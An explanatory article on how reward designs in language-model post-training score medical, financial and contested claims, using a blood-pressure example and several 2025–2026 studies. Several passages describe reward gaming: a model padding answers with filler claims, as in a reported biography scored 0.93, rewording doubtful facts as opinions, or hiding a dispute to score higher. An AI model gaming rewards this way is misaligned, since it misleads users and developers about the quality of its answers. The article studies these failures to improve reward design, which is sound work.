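# How reward designs handle contested, probabilistic and time-sensitive claims

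## How the claims in an answer become a reward

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it in a second stage, called post-training, to make its answers useful to people. Much of post-training uses rewards, which are numbers that the training process assigns to answers. The process then changes the model so that answers like those with high rewards become more likely.

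A reward is easy to compute for a sum or a short piece of code, because a program can compare the result with a known solution. Advice about health, money or law is harder to score. It contains many claims, meaning statements that a reader can consider on their own, and some of them give probabilities, were true last year but no longer are, or are disputed by qualified people. Reward designers still have to give these claims a number, even if it is zero, and training moves the model toward answers that score higher.

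### Two answers, two numbers

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what to do about a blood pressure of 134/84. During training, the model writes several answers to this question. One calls the reading normal and advises doing nothing. Another explains that US doctors class it as stage 1 hypertension, and suggests measuring blood pressure at home for a few weeks and taking the results to a doctor. Say the first answer gets a reward of 0.2 and the second gets 0.8.

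A program now makes very small changes to the model's internal numbers, so that the second answer becomes a little more likely and the first a little less. Nobody corrects individual sentences or enters facts, and the score of 0.8 doesn't show which part of the answer earned it. The changes make the correct stage more likely, but also the answer's length, tone and degree of confidence. Over many thousands of questions, the model picks up whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, so if they tend to sound certain, it will too.

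Often only the differences between rewards affect training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) rescale the rewards within each group of answers to the same question, so an answer gains by scoring higher than the others in its group, whatever its absolute score. A reward that gives a careful claim and a rash one the same mark therefore does nothing to favour the careful one. Some designers also add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, as in the training objective of *Only Say What You Know* (2026). Plesner and colleagues trained without an effective penalty of that kind, so only the reward guided training in their runs.

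### Where the number comes from

The oldest and simplest source is an answer key, a stored answer or guideline that a program checks the response against. Training on mathematics and code mostly works like this. So does training on short factual questions, where the key holds "stage 1" and the program checks whether the answer matches. The wording need not match exactly. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each short answer with the reference answer and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

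A key can also be much longer than a word. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 436 monographs from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into patient scenarios with criteria for a good reply. A second model grades each reply on a four-point scale from acceptable to major deviation. They built this to test models, but a designer could also use the grade as a reward in training. Their work also shows a weakness of any key, which is that it reflects where and when it was written. They needed two sets of criteria for patients whose treatment differs between the US and international editions, and the same reply can pass under one set and fail under the other.

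Longer answers contain too many statements to check against a single answer key, so designers check each claim separately. A program splits the answer into claims. A verifier, usually a language model with access to search, looks for evidence on each claim and labels the claim by comparing it with that evidence. The labels are then combined into a total. In the evaluation that Amatya and colleagues ran, the verifier read ten web search results per claim.

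Splitting an answer into claims takes care, because each claim has to make sense out of context. "They advise drugs at 10%" is useless on its own because it doesn't identify who "they" are or what the 10% refers to. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a checklist for scoring the claims. A claim scores zero unless it is one complete sentence with one checkable proposition. If it passes, 40% of its score depends on whether a reader who had only that sentence could find the right evidence, and 30% on whether it names its subjects clearly. Qualifiers such as the time, conditions and scope account for 15%, so a claim that has lost its date can still score well.

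How the verdicts on individual claims are combined matters just as much. If the reward were the share of claims that the evidence supports, the safest answer would be one short sentence that nobody could fault. The reward in one of the methods that *Only Say What You Know* uses for comparison therefore includes credit for detail and relevance. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stricter rule for long answers. The factual score is one if the verifier finds support for every claim and zero otherwise, minus penalties for bad formatting and poor information density. Short answers in the same system get a rule-based score. Under the rule for long answers, one disputed sentence can reduce the factual score of a twenty-sentence answer to zero, even if the other nineteen sentences are supported.

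"Supported" here means only that the evidence the verifier found agrees with the claim. It does not mean that the claim is true.

Rewards can also come from ratings by people or other models. In the classic version, people see two answers to a question and pick the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which *C2* (2026) describes as a learned proxy for human preferences, and the reward model's scores then serve as the reward. Picks need no answer key, so designers use them where nobody can check an answer against a known truth. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) starts from that situation. But a pick doesn't record the rater's reasons, so it doesn't show whether the rater preferred an answer for giving the right stage or for being friendlier.

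A rubric, which is a list of weighted written criteria, supplies some of the reasons. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's answer) marks each criterion as met or not met. An invented rubric for the blood pressure question might give five points for naming the stage, give three for suggesting repeat readings, and subtract four for telling the person to begin medication without seeing a doctor. An answer that names the stage and suggests repeat readings gets all eight points, but only four if it also tells the person to begin medication without seeing a doctor. Plesner and colleagues trained models in this way on medical, legal and financial questions. They compare the judge to a teaching assistant who sometimes marks homework wrongly, and they accept that there is no perfect marker to check the judge against, since deciding whether an answer meets a criterion is itself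 a judgment call.

Whoever writes the criteria makes an earlier, less visible judgment. According to *C2*, most rubrics come from human annotators or commercial models, and most training methods assume the rubric is correct. A criterion such as "advises starting medication" would settle a medical dispute before the model answered.

### Six claims

Advice needs all of these sources because its sentences make such different kinds of claims. In this example, the person with the 134/84 reading has also given their age, cholesterol and other details, and has no diabetes, kidney disease or history of heart trouble. The first five claims below come from the reply to that person, and the last comes from a reply to someone who asked where to put their savings.

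| Short name | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stage claim | This is stage 1 hypertension under the US classification. | Settled fact |
| Threshold claim | US guidance advises drugs at stage 1 when ten-year risk is 10% or more. | Time-sensitive claim |
| Risk claim | Your ten-year risk is about 8%. | Risk estimate |
| Tablets claim | You should start tablets now. | Contested recommendation |
| Side-effects claim | Avoiding side effects matters more to you than a small fall in risk. | Judgment |
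| Shares claim | Share prices will probably be higher in a year. | Forecast |

The reply is not very good, because it contradicts itself. The threshold and risk claims together imply that this person can wait, the tablets claim implies the opposite, and the side-effects claim again favors waiting. A verifier that labels each claim separately would miss the contradiction. A person or model judge would have to read the whole answer to catch it.

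No single source of reward suits all six claims. A short key can settle the stage claim. A verifier with search suits the threshold claim, as long as the search finds the current guideline. A designer would probably use a rubric or a panel of doctors for the tablets claim. Only the user knows whether the side-effects claim is true, and nothing suggests that the chatbot asked them. A well-designed extraction program might drop that claim as uncheckable. Otherwise, the claim would go to the verifier, whose search would find nothing to support it.

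Even the stage claim is settled only because it names its classification. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2025 US guideline, puts stage 1 at 130 to 139 systolic or 80 to 89 diastolic, so 134/84 qualifies on both counts. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) confirms that these categories have not changed since 2017. Earlier US categories were different. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* records that the US committee of 1993 classed systolic readings of 130 to 139 as "high-normal". In October 2026 the International Society of Hypertension's *ISH Hypertension news* (2026) announced a global guideline that classes 134/84 as "elevated" and keeps the diagnosis of hypertension at 140/90. Without the words "under the US classification", a claim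 that any competent marker would accept becomes one on which doctors in different countries disagree. Strictly, the claim should also name the edition, because the US categories have changed before.

### Three ways to resist sorting

Claims that fall between settled fact and judgment cause most of the problems. They are uncertain for unrelated reasons, so one kind of mark for every "uncertain" claim doesn't suit them all.

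Whether the threshold claim is true depends on the date. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2017 rule, which used the claim's 10% threshold, and the 2025 rule, which replaced it with 7.5% on a different risk calculator. Experts need not be in doubt about either rule. A verifier that finds a page from 2019 will label the claim supported, and one that finds a page from 2026 will label it refuted, though both will have read their page correctly. They disagree because "US guidance advises" has no as-of date, the date for which the speaker asserts the claim. If the claim is reworded as "the 2017 US guideline advised", its truth no longer changes over time.

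Adding a date doesn't help with the risk claim, because the outcome is a matter of chance. A ten-year risk of 8% means that about eight in a hundred people with the same details would be expected to have a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure within ten years. Whether this particular person has one doesn't settle whether the 8% was right. A verifier can usefully confirm that the calculator returns 8% for these details, but that only checks the calculator's output. The shares claim has the same problem over a shorter period. Prices may fall over the year even if "probably" was a fair reading of the odds when the chatbot wrote it, and an answer key filled in afterwards would mark the claim false.

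The tablets claim is hard to settle because experts disagree about how to treat the same patient. The American Heart Association's summary recommends drugs, alongside changes in diet and exercise, for people at 130/80 or above whose predicted ten-year risk is 7.5% or more. Below that risk, it recommends drugs only if three to six months of such changes have not brought the pressure down. The European guidelines of 2023 and 2024 reserve drugs at this level for high-risk groups, according to a commentary for European kidney specialists by Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026), *2025 AHA/ACC … guideline for the prevention, detection, evaluation and management of high blood pressure in adults*. Where resources allow, the new global guideline is closer to the American one, recommending drugs for most people in this range, but only after three months of lifestyle changes for those at low risk.

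Kanbay and colleagues find that the guidelines mostly agree on whom to treat and on a target below 130/80, and van den Born et al. (2026) see a general trend toward earlier treatment in all of them. The remaining disputes concern people at lower risk, how far to lower blood pressure, and what to call the condition. A person at 134/84 with a middling risk is close to the point where the guidelines disagree, so a rubric writer in Boston and one in Milan could in good faith write opposite criteria for them.

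A single claim can be contested, probabilistic and time-sensitive, and the tablets claim is all three. The guidance behind it changed in August 2025, so a predicted risk of 8% on the new calculator is above the threshold, while 8% on the old one was below it. The two calculators count different illnesses, so the same person will rarely score 8% on both. Whether the tablets prevent anything for this person is a matter of chance, and the European committees would want to know more before prescribing them. The side-effects claim also matters here, since a patient who dreads side effects may reasonably decline what a committee recommends. Bergamaschi and colleagues count patient preferences among the sound reasons clinicians have for departing from guidance.

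A designer can avoid nearly all of these problems by rewriting the claim. "The 2025 US guideline recommends drugs for people with your reading and a predicted risk of 8%" has a date and a named source, so a verifier can check it in seconds. But it reports what a committee advises, and the person asked what to do. A design that rewards only checkable claims will tend to produce answers full of supported reports like this one that don't recommend what the person should do.

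## Sorting claims into kinds and how often it goes wrong

A reward can treat a forecast about share prices differently from a claim about the stage of someone's blood pressure only if a program has already classified them as different kinds of claim. Usually a language model does this, using a prompt that lists the possible kinds. The designer chooses what text the classifier receives, which kinds it can pick from, and what happens to each kind of claim. Classification mistakes are easy to miss because the later verifier or judge may work correctly on a claim it should not have received.

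Suppose the classifier receives only the threshold claim, about drugs at a ten-year risk of 10% or more. The wording doesn't show that the figure is old, so "settled fact" is a reasonable label. If the classifier also received ten search results, it would probably see both the old figure and the new one. It could then label the claim as out of date, if its list includes that label. If the list has only "fact" and "opinion", the claim counts as fact with or without the search results, and the verifier receives it without a warning.

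In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) show that a claim's label can depend heavily on the evidence used to judge it. Two language models, with a person to break ties, labeled 800 claims from peer reviews at two AI conferences as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. They labeled each claim once from the discussion between reviewers and authors, and again from the paper under review. They left 84 claims undetermined when working from the discussion and 359 when working from the paper. Only 175 claims received the same label both times.

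### Where fact-checkers put predictions

Fact-checkers had to sort claims into kinds well before reward designers did. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used to define a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", but found this insufficient for its volunteers. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) replaced the definition with seven classes: personal experience, quantities, correlation or causation, current laws or rules, predictions, other claims, and sentences that make no claim.

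Predictions have their own class. The example given to volunteers was a sentence reporting that the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research body, expects school funding to fall by 5% by 2019. This example is not clear-cut, because the fall in funding is a forecast but a fact-checker can look up whether the institute made it. The schema puts quotes under "other".

Eighty volunteers labeled 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of political television programs, with up to five volunteers per sentence. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.46 across the seven classes and 0.53 when they merged the classes into claims and non-claims, counting predictions as claims. It reached 0.70 only when they counted only quantities as claims and left out predictions and personal experience. They used the version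 that scored 0.53 because fact-checkers didn't want to miss anything.

The program they trained on these labels found 27% of the predictions and 4% of the statements about current laws and rules, which is probably the class closest to the threshold claim. It was a simple classifier with only 181 predictions and 78 rules to work with, and a current language model would presumably do much better. The volunteers' disagreement is probably less outdated, since better software doesn't make the boundary between a prediction and a claim clearer.

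In *AVERITEC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) avoided the problem by labelling claims by type and discarding the speculative ones, which they describe as "unverifiable statements about future events or personal opinions". Their dataset holds 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. Annotators gave each claim one or more types. They marked a claim as speculative if the main task was to assess whether a prediction is plausible, as with "the price of crude oil will rise next year", and as an opinion if it was a non-factual view, such as "cannabis should be legalized". The shares claim would be discarded. The tablets claim might be too, since "you should start tablets now" resembles "cannabis should be legalized".

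Claims that stayed in the dataset got one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Under the annotation guidelines, the last verdict covers claims on which sources contradict each other, claims that are true but misleading, and sometimes claims that omit a recent change. A dispute among doctors, a half-truth and an old treatment threshold could all get this verdict, and a reward based only on the verdict would treat them alike.

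The dataset also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Two annotators gave a verdict on each claim, and if they disagreed, new annotators started again. If the new verdicts also differed, the researchers threw the claim away. Roughly a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset needed a second round. Even after this filtering, when fresh annotators redid 100 of the claims, their agreement with the original verdicts was 0.62 on a chance-corrected scale like the one above.

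Some training methods now apply a similar filter and penalize answers that fail it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to break its answer into claims and state its confidence in each. Another language model scores whether the claims are objective, self-contained and independently verifiable. If that score is too low, the whole answer earns −1. An answer that passes this and the other format checks earns 0.4 for every correct claim and loses 0.6 for every incorrect one, so ten claims with eight correct would earn 2.0. Under this rule, the model can raise its reward by leaving out the shares claim and the side-effects claim, and it learns nothing about whether they were reasonable.

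One of Liu and Wang's worked examples, about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago, shows how a judgment removed by such a filter can return in the final answer. The model's reasoning notes that people widely saw the defendants' trial as unjust. The list of claims keeps only the checkable part, that the court convicted them of conspiracy although nobody presented evidence linking them to the bomb. The final answer then brings back "widely regarded as unjust", which the verifier never receives, in a sentence that carries the checkable claim's 0.99 confidence.

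Sorting claims into objective and subjective does not necessarily separate the easy ones from the hard ones. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had a language model, o4-mini, tag their 800 review claims. It tagged 444 as objective and 356, including recommendations and forward-looking judgments, as subjective. Two models then labeled the claims, and a person had to settle 41.4% of the objective ones and 38.2% of the subjective ones. In a sample of 300 claims that people had labeled independently, the final labels matched theirs 90.5% of the time for objective claims and 90.1% for subjective ones. Some of the tags may be wrong, but people can also disagree about claims that are factual in form. If a reviewer complains that a paper lacks an important experiment, for example, people may disagree about whether another experiment in the paper already serves the same purpose.

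### Five reasons why sources disagree

When a claim is hard to classify as fact or not, it is more useful to ask why sources disagree about it. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions on that basis. The team, mainly at Google, collected 458 questions from existing datasets known for outdated, ambiguous or disputed answers, with about nine web pages for each. Two annotators read the pages, assigned each question one of five types and discussed their differences, and a third annotator reviewed the result. Each type comes with a description of how such questions should be answered.

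| Type | Example question | Questions | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 161 | Answers directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | 115 | Combines the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | 115 | Describes the disagreement and summarizes each side neutrally |
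| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 62 | Gives the latest figure, and may mention older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | 5 | Ignores the source that is wrong |

The difficult distinction is between complementary and conflicting answers. Annotators had to judge whether one person could reasonably agree with all of the answers. For example, "buses are faster" and "cars are faster" are complementary because the answer depends on the city, but claims that fasting does and doesn't help the same group of diabetics conflict.

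The researchers then gave five language models the question, the pages, definitions of the five types, and an example or two of each. The models chose the right type for between 53.1% and 65.3% of the questions, so the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was wrong on about one in three. Always answering "no conflict" would have been right for 35%.

A separate test measured how much knowing a question's type improves the answer. Models answered the same questions, and a model judge decided whether each answer met the requirements of the question's type. The judge matched human raters 89% of the time on 100 answers. Without any information about the type, 59.4% to 68.3% of answers met the requirements, depending on the model. Supplying the true type raised this share by 24 percentage points on average. Supplying the type the model had predicted raised it by only 9 points, and asking the model to predict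 the type and write the answer in one step raised it by 5.5.

The gap is widest for contested questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, handled 36.2% of them properly when it wasn't given the question's type, 73.3% when given its own predicted type, and 87.9% when given the true type. When it failed, it usually gave only one side, or gave several sides while leaning heavily toward one. The model could therefore summarize a dispute fairly, but it mostly didn't unless the prompt identified the question as disputed.

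A verifier would have detected very little of this. The search results supported about 96% of the factual sentences in this model's answers, whether or not the model had information about the type. An answer that reports only one side of a medical dispute can consist entirely of supported sentences, and a reward that counts supported sentences would give it a nearly perfect score.

Predicted types also made the same model's behavior worse on questions with no conflict. It behaved properly 78.4% of the time without a type, 74.7% with its predicted type and 90.1% with the true type. With predicted types, some answers presumably described a dispute that didn't exist.

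Classifying a claim can also mean taking a side in a dispute. The prompt's example of misinformation is the question "What is the capital of Israel?", with Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the incorrect one. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem and Israeli law names it the capital, but most other governments don't recognize that and keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv. A page naming Tel Aviv may just contain a careless error. But a classifier that generalizes from this example could label other diplomatic disputes as misinformation, and the rule for misinformation is to ignore the side judged incorrect.

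Some claims from the blood pressure conversation don't fit clearly into any of the five types. Analysts disagree about where share prices will be in a year, so the shares claim would probably count as conflicting opinions. That type calls for a neutral summary of views, but a probability would be more useful. The two calculators return different risks for the same patient partly because they count different illnesses, which would make their results complementary, and partly because one replaced the other, which would make the older result outdated. No annotator needed the extra "other" category, but the researchers had picked their questions from datasets of changing, ambiguous and controversial answers, which weren't designed to collect forecasts or risk estimates.

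The scheme also gives each question a single type. An answer about 134/84 contains a settled classification, a risk estimate and a contested recommendation, so one label would fit only part of it. To use the scheme in a reward, a designer would have to apply it to each claim separately, with its own search results, and the 65.3% might not carry over.

### Newer and cheaper classifiers

In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the sorting test with newer systems, focusing on decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options and write no text. This makes them fast and cheap to run, which matters if a program has to sort every claim in every answer. The researchers used 52 questions to choose settings and tested 11 decision models on the other 406, copying the definitions and examples word for word from the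 original prompt.

The decision models got between 50.0% and 67.0% right. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current Google model that writes text in the ordinary way, got 70.0%. With this many questions, differences of less than about five points could be chance. The earlier winner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.3% on these questions and 60.7% on the full set, below the 65.3% that Cattan and colleagues had published. The hosted model may have changed since then, so 61.3% is probably the fair score to compare with 70.0%. More reasoning didn't help, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell to 66.7% at its default setting, which uses more reasoning.

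That is slow progress compared with how quickly language models have improved at mathematics and coding over the same period. Part of the remaining 30% may come from the labels, because even a better model can't reliably match a label that could reasonably have been different. Cattan and colleagues call the boundaries between some types subtle, and their own annotators needed a round of discussion to agree.

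Most of the decision models recognized contested questions fairly well when they chose directly among the five types. They did much worse when the researchers split the choice into yes/no questions, which looks like the more careful method. The program asked whether the sources differ, whether all their answers could be correct at once, whether the topic is a matter of opinion, whether some pages are out of date, and whether some are wrong. It then combined the replies. If *d* is the probability that the sources differ and *c* the probability that their answers are compatible, the combination is:

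- no conflict: 1 − *d*
- complementary: *d* × *c*
- the other three types together: *d* × (1 − *c*), divided in proportion to their own yes/no replies

The result depends heavily on *c*. On the practice set, one decision model, Jev 1.13, gave complementary questions a sensible average *c* of 0.81, but it also gave contested questions an average of 0.69. If the sources clearly differ, so that *d* is 1, a *c* of 0.69 assigns 0.69 to "complementary". The remaining 0.31 is split among opinion, outdated information and misinformation, so "conflicting opinions" can't get the largest share. On the test questions, Jev 1.13 classified 89 of the 102 contested questions as complementary.

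The mistake is understandable, because people who disagree about tablets at 134/84 could often agree that tablets suit some patients and not others, and on that reading the guidelines of different countries are compatible. Jev 1.13 was reasonably good at recognizing a matter of opinion when asked directly, so the researchers moved the opinion question to the front. This raised its overall accuracy from 47.3% to 63.5%, about the same as it got by choosing directly (61.8%). The new order didn't beat the direct choice for any of the other ten models, and it was clearly worse for four of them.

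Khatri and colleagues also repeated the answer-writing test, and their results make the 36.2% look less reliable. By their judge's count, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off handled 82.4% of contested questions properly when given no type and 97.1% when given the true type. Their judge was more lenient than the original one, and they ran the model with a different setting. Across all questions, the correct type added 7.4 points under one of the two judges they tried and 5.7 under the other. A type predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash added 3.7 points under the first judge and nothing under the second. Knowing the right type improves answers, but it's unclear whether predicted types are worth using when more than a third of them are wrong.

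### Which mix-ups do the most damage

An accuracy score counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do more harm than others when the classifier's labels feed into a training reward. The worst case is probably a contested claim that the classifier labels as settled. If a European guideline on treating a blood pressure of 134/84 is classified as misinformation, the model is supposed to ignore it, and a reward built on that rule would penalize an answer for mentioning that European committees might wait to treat. The model would learn to hide the disagreement and sound confident.

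Classifying a contested claim as outdated does similar harm, though less obviously, because the rule for outdated claims is to prefer the newest source. The newest major guideline, the global one from October 2026, does not count 134/84 as hypertension. A reward that followed the rule would favor that answer for an American patient, even though the US committee hasn't changed its position and the global guideline didn't replace the American one.

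Labelling it as complementary is a milder mistake, because the answer would still contain both views. But the answer wouldn't show that the experts who hold them disagree, which somebody deciding whether to start tablets would want to know.

Treating settled claims as contested teaches a model to hedge. If the classifier did this with the stage claim, the reward would favor an answer that presents two sides of a settled question. Each such mistake matters less than hiding a dispute, since the answer still includes the correct claim. But settled claims are probably much more common in ordinary use than in a benchmark built to find conflicts, so even a low error rate would produce many of these mistakes. When the classifier treats an outdated threshold as still disputed, the reader may think that 10% and 7.5% are both current advice.

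When a forecast is misclassified as an ordinary factual claim, as the shares claim easily could be, its reward has little to do with whether it was sensible when the model made it.

The pattern of the errors also matters. Random errors add noise, much of which should average out over thousands of training questions, but a classifier that sends nearly all contested questions to the same wrong class pushes the model in the same direction every time. That makes the 89 out of 102 more worrying than the 47.3% accuracy alone would be. A designer would learn more from a table of which types the classifier confuses than from its overall score.

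Khatri and colleagues found that shuffling the order of the search results changed the chosen type for between 5.4% and 42.1% of questions, depending on the decision model, and for 9.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, because some changes corrected errors and others introduced them. In training, though, two equally good answers could get different rewards because a search engine listed the same pages in a different order.

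Removing every publication date from the search results hardly changed accuracy. The models seem to recognize old information from wording such as "former" or "as of", or from conflicting figures. Old guideline pages are rarely marked as old, so the models could miss outdated information when the search returns only old pages.

The benchmark also can't show how a model's wording might affect the classifier, because its classifiers read the question and the search results, which the model under training doesn't write. If a classifier instead reads claims taken from the model's answer, the model could learn to phrase its recommendations as factual reports, such as "Many doctors would start tablets now", because they then pass as checkable.

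### Sending uncertain cases to a better judge

Unlike a classifier that returns only a label, a decision model gives a probability with each choice, so a designer can accept the confident choices and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. This works only if the wrong choices tend to be less confident. Khatri and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's confidence on a question it got right with its confidence on one it got wrong. The right choice had the higher confidence 64% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

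The models' confidence was only a modest signal of error, but it was still useful. The researchers sent the quarter of questions on which each decision model was least confident to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This raised the accuracy of Perplexity's Decider v1.2, one of the better models, from 66.7% to 70.2%, which matched Gemini 3.8 Flash alone at 27% of the cost. Sending a random quarter would have given 67.6%. For eight of the 11 models, the combination was statistically indistinguishable from using Gemini 3.8 Flash on every question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions was among the most accurate models, but its confidence predicted its errors so poorly that escalating by confidence did no better than escalating at random.

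The probabilities also contain information that the top label leaves out. In 96 questions where the sources agreed, the researchers rewrote one page to give a wrong answer. Most of the decision models labeled fewer than half of these cases as misinformation. But ten of the 11 models gave a doctored case a higher probability of misinformation than an untouched one at least 75% of the time. A program that used this probability could flag many of the cases the label missed.

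Escalating uncertain claims to a better judge saves money and helps keep the reward from applying the wrong rule to the claims most likely to be missorted. If no better judge is available, the designer can give the claim a neutral mark, which does less harm than rewarding the model for hiding a dispute. But escalation doesn't catch confident mistakes, and it can't do much better than the final judge, which was wrong on 30% of the questions here.

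Doctors could replace it for medical claims, though they often disagree with one another as well. That disagreement is useful for sorting, because a claim that qualified experts answer differently is a contested one. If several doctors who know the same evidence split over whether somebody with a blood pressure of 134/84 should start tablets, the claim can be classified as contested. A majority vote would hide that disagreement.

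## What a claim earns when evidence neither confirms nor refutes it

A verifier can receive the right claim, run a sensible search and still not reach a yes or a no, because the pages it finds may not address the point or may contradict one another. The reward formula has to handle the claim anyway, and designers mostly choose among four rules. They count the claim as unsupported, leave it out of the count, give it a value of its own, or penalize it only if a page contradicts it.

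In medicine, the rule for uncertain claims probably affects more claims than the rule for false ones. For *MEDFACT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer 1,321 medical questions in Chinese, split the answers into 7,409 claims worth checking, and retrieved three web pages for each claim. Students with medical backgrounds then corrected a model's draft labels. The pages fully supported 66.4% of the claims, partly supported 20.7% and refuted 1.0%. The students labeled 10.1% uncertain, about ten times the share refuted, because the pages dealt with the right subject but neither supported nor refuted the claim.

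A claim in this dataset can be labeled uncertain even when doctors are sure of the answer. One claim gave the normal range for an enzyme in blood tests, which any laboratory manual would settle, but the page that the search found described the enzyme without giving a range. A real dispute could easily be labeled refuted instead, because the labeling rules treat a claim as refuted if any evidence contradicts it. If an American page supported tablets at 134/84 and a European page opposed them, the tablets claim would count as refuted.

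Verifiers are also bad at recognizing uncertain claims. Chen and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a labeler finds most of the uncertain claims and rarely mislabels other claims as uncertain. People scored 70 on uncertain claims, compared with 96 on supported ones. The best language model not trained on the dataset scored 47, and the best one trained on it scored 51. Four of the nine setups without such training scored 4 or less. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

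To compare the four rules, consider an answer about the 134/84 reading that makes ten claims. The verifier supports nine and can't settle the tenth. A second version adds the tablets claim, that the person should start tablets now. Suppose the verifier has a 50% chance of finding support for the tablets claim, a 30% chance of finding a page that contradicts it, and a 20% chance of finding nothing decisive. These chances are invented, but plausible for advice on which guidelines differ.

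### Counting the claim as unsupported

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) introduced a training method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. It uses a faster version of VeriScore, a program that checks long answers claim by claim against search results. If the program extracts *T* claims and finds support for *S* of them, the main part of the reward is:

*S* / (1 + *T*)

The 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. A claim that the evidence doesn't settle adds to *T* but not to *S*, just as a false claim does.

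Suppose an answer gains one more claim, which the verifier will support with probability *p*. The expected reward becomes (*S* + *p*) / (2 + *T*), which is an increase only if *p* exceeds *S* / (1 + *T*). For the blood pressure answer, with nine supported claims out of ten, *p* must exceed 9/11, or about 0.82. The tablets claim has a 0.5 chance of support, so adding it lowers the expected reward from 0.818 to 0.792. Over many questions, training favors the version that doesn't say what to do.

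The bar depends on the rest of the answer. If the verifier supported only three of the ten claims, the bar would be 3/11, or 0.27, and the tablets claim would raise the reward. The formula therefore encourages a model that is usually wrong to keep guessing and teaches one that is usually right to drop all but near-certain claims. It also can't distinguish a claim that has a 0.5 chance because doctors disagree from one that has a 0.5 chance because the model guessed a date.

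Other parts of the reward could offset this loss, but they are weak. FactGRPO adds 0.1 if a model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer. Since the tablets claim lowers the reward by about 0.027, it would have to raise the chance of winning that comparison by about 27 percentage points to offset the loss. The formula also includes a bonus for detail, a weight times log(1 + *S*), but the released settings put the weight at zero. A weight of about 0.56 would offset the loss from the tablets claim, and also the loss from a guessed date with the same chance of support.

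Adding a claim that is certain to find support always raises the score, even if the claim has nothing to do with the question. An eleventh supported claim raises the blood pressure answer's score from 0.818 to 0.833, and ten extra ones raise it to 0.905. Amatya and colleagues found answers with such claims in their FactGRPO training run. Asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward.

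They call such statements filler claims, and found them in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, even in a second run that included the bonus from the model judge. But all the long-answer methods they tested produced filler in 36% to 46% of their biographies, with FactGRPO at the bottom of that range. The reward therefore favors filler, but these results don't show that this fairly short training run taught the model to write more of it.

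Counting unsettled claims as unsupported also makes the reward depend heavily on the search. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the evidence supported about a third of the rejected claims. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

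### Leaving the claim out

VeriScore first extracts only the claims that evidence could verify, so opinions and advice should never enter the count. "You should start tablets now" would probably drop out, while "US guidance recommends tablets for people like you" would stay. If the verifier finds nothing decisive about an extracted claim, that claim counts as unsupported.

A claim that the program leaves out changes neither *S* nor *T*, so the factual reward is the same whether the claim is sensible, reckless or absent. The model can therefore avoid a penalty by rewording a doubtful fact as an opinion. In the blood pressure answer, rewording the one unsettled claim so that the program no longer extracts it raises the reward from 9/11 to 9/10. "Tablets would cut your risk of a stroke by a third" might become "tablets would be a sensible precaution", which tells the reader less and is harder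 to check.

A designer also can't rely on the program to leave out the same claims every time. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The tablets claim could lower the score in one run and have no effect in the next.

Liu and Wang close the loophole by penalizing uncheckable claims. In one stage of their training, the reward includes the share of an answer's claims that a model judge labels verifiable. If one claim out of ten is uncheckable, deleting it raises this part of the reward from 0.9 to 1.0. Like their filter for uncheckable claims, this rewards the model for giving no advice.

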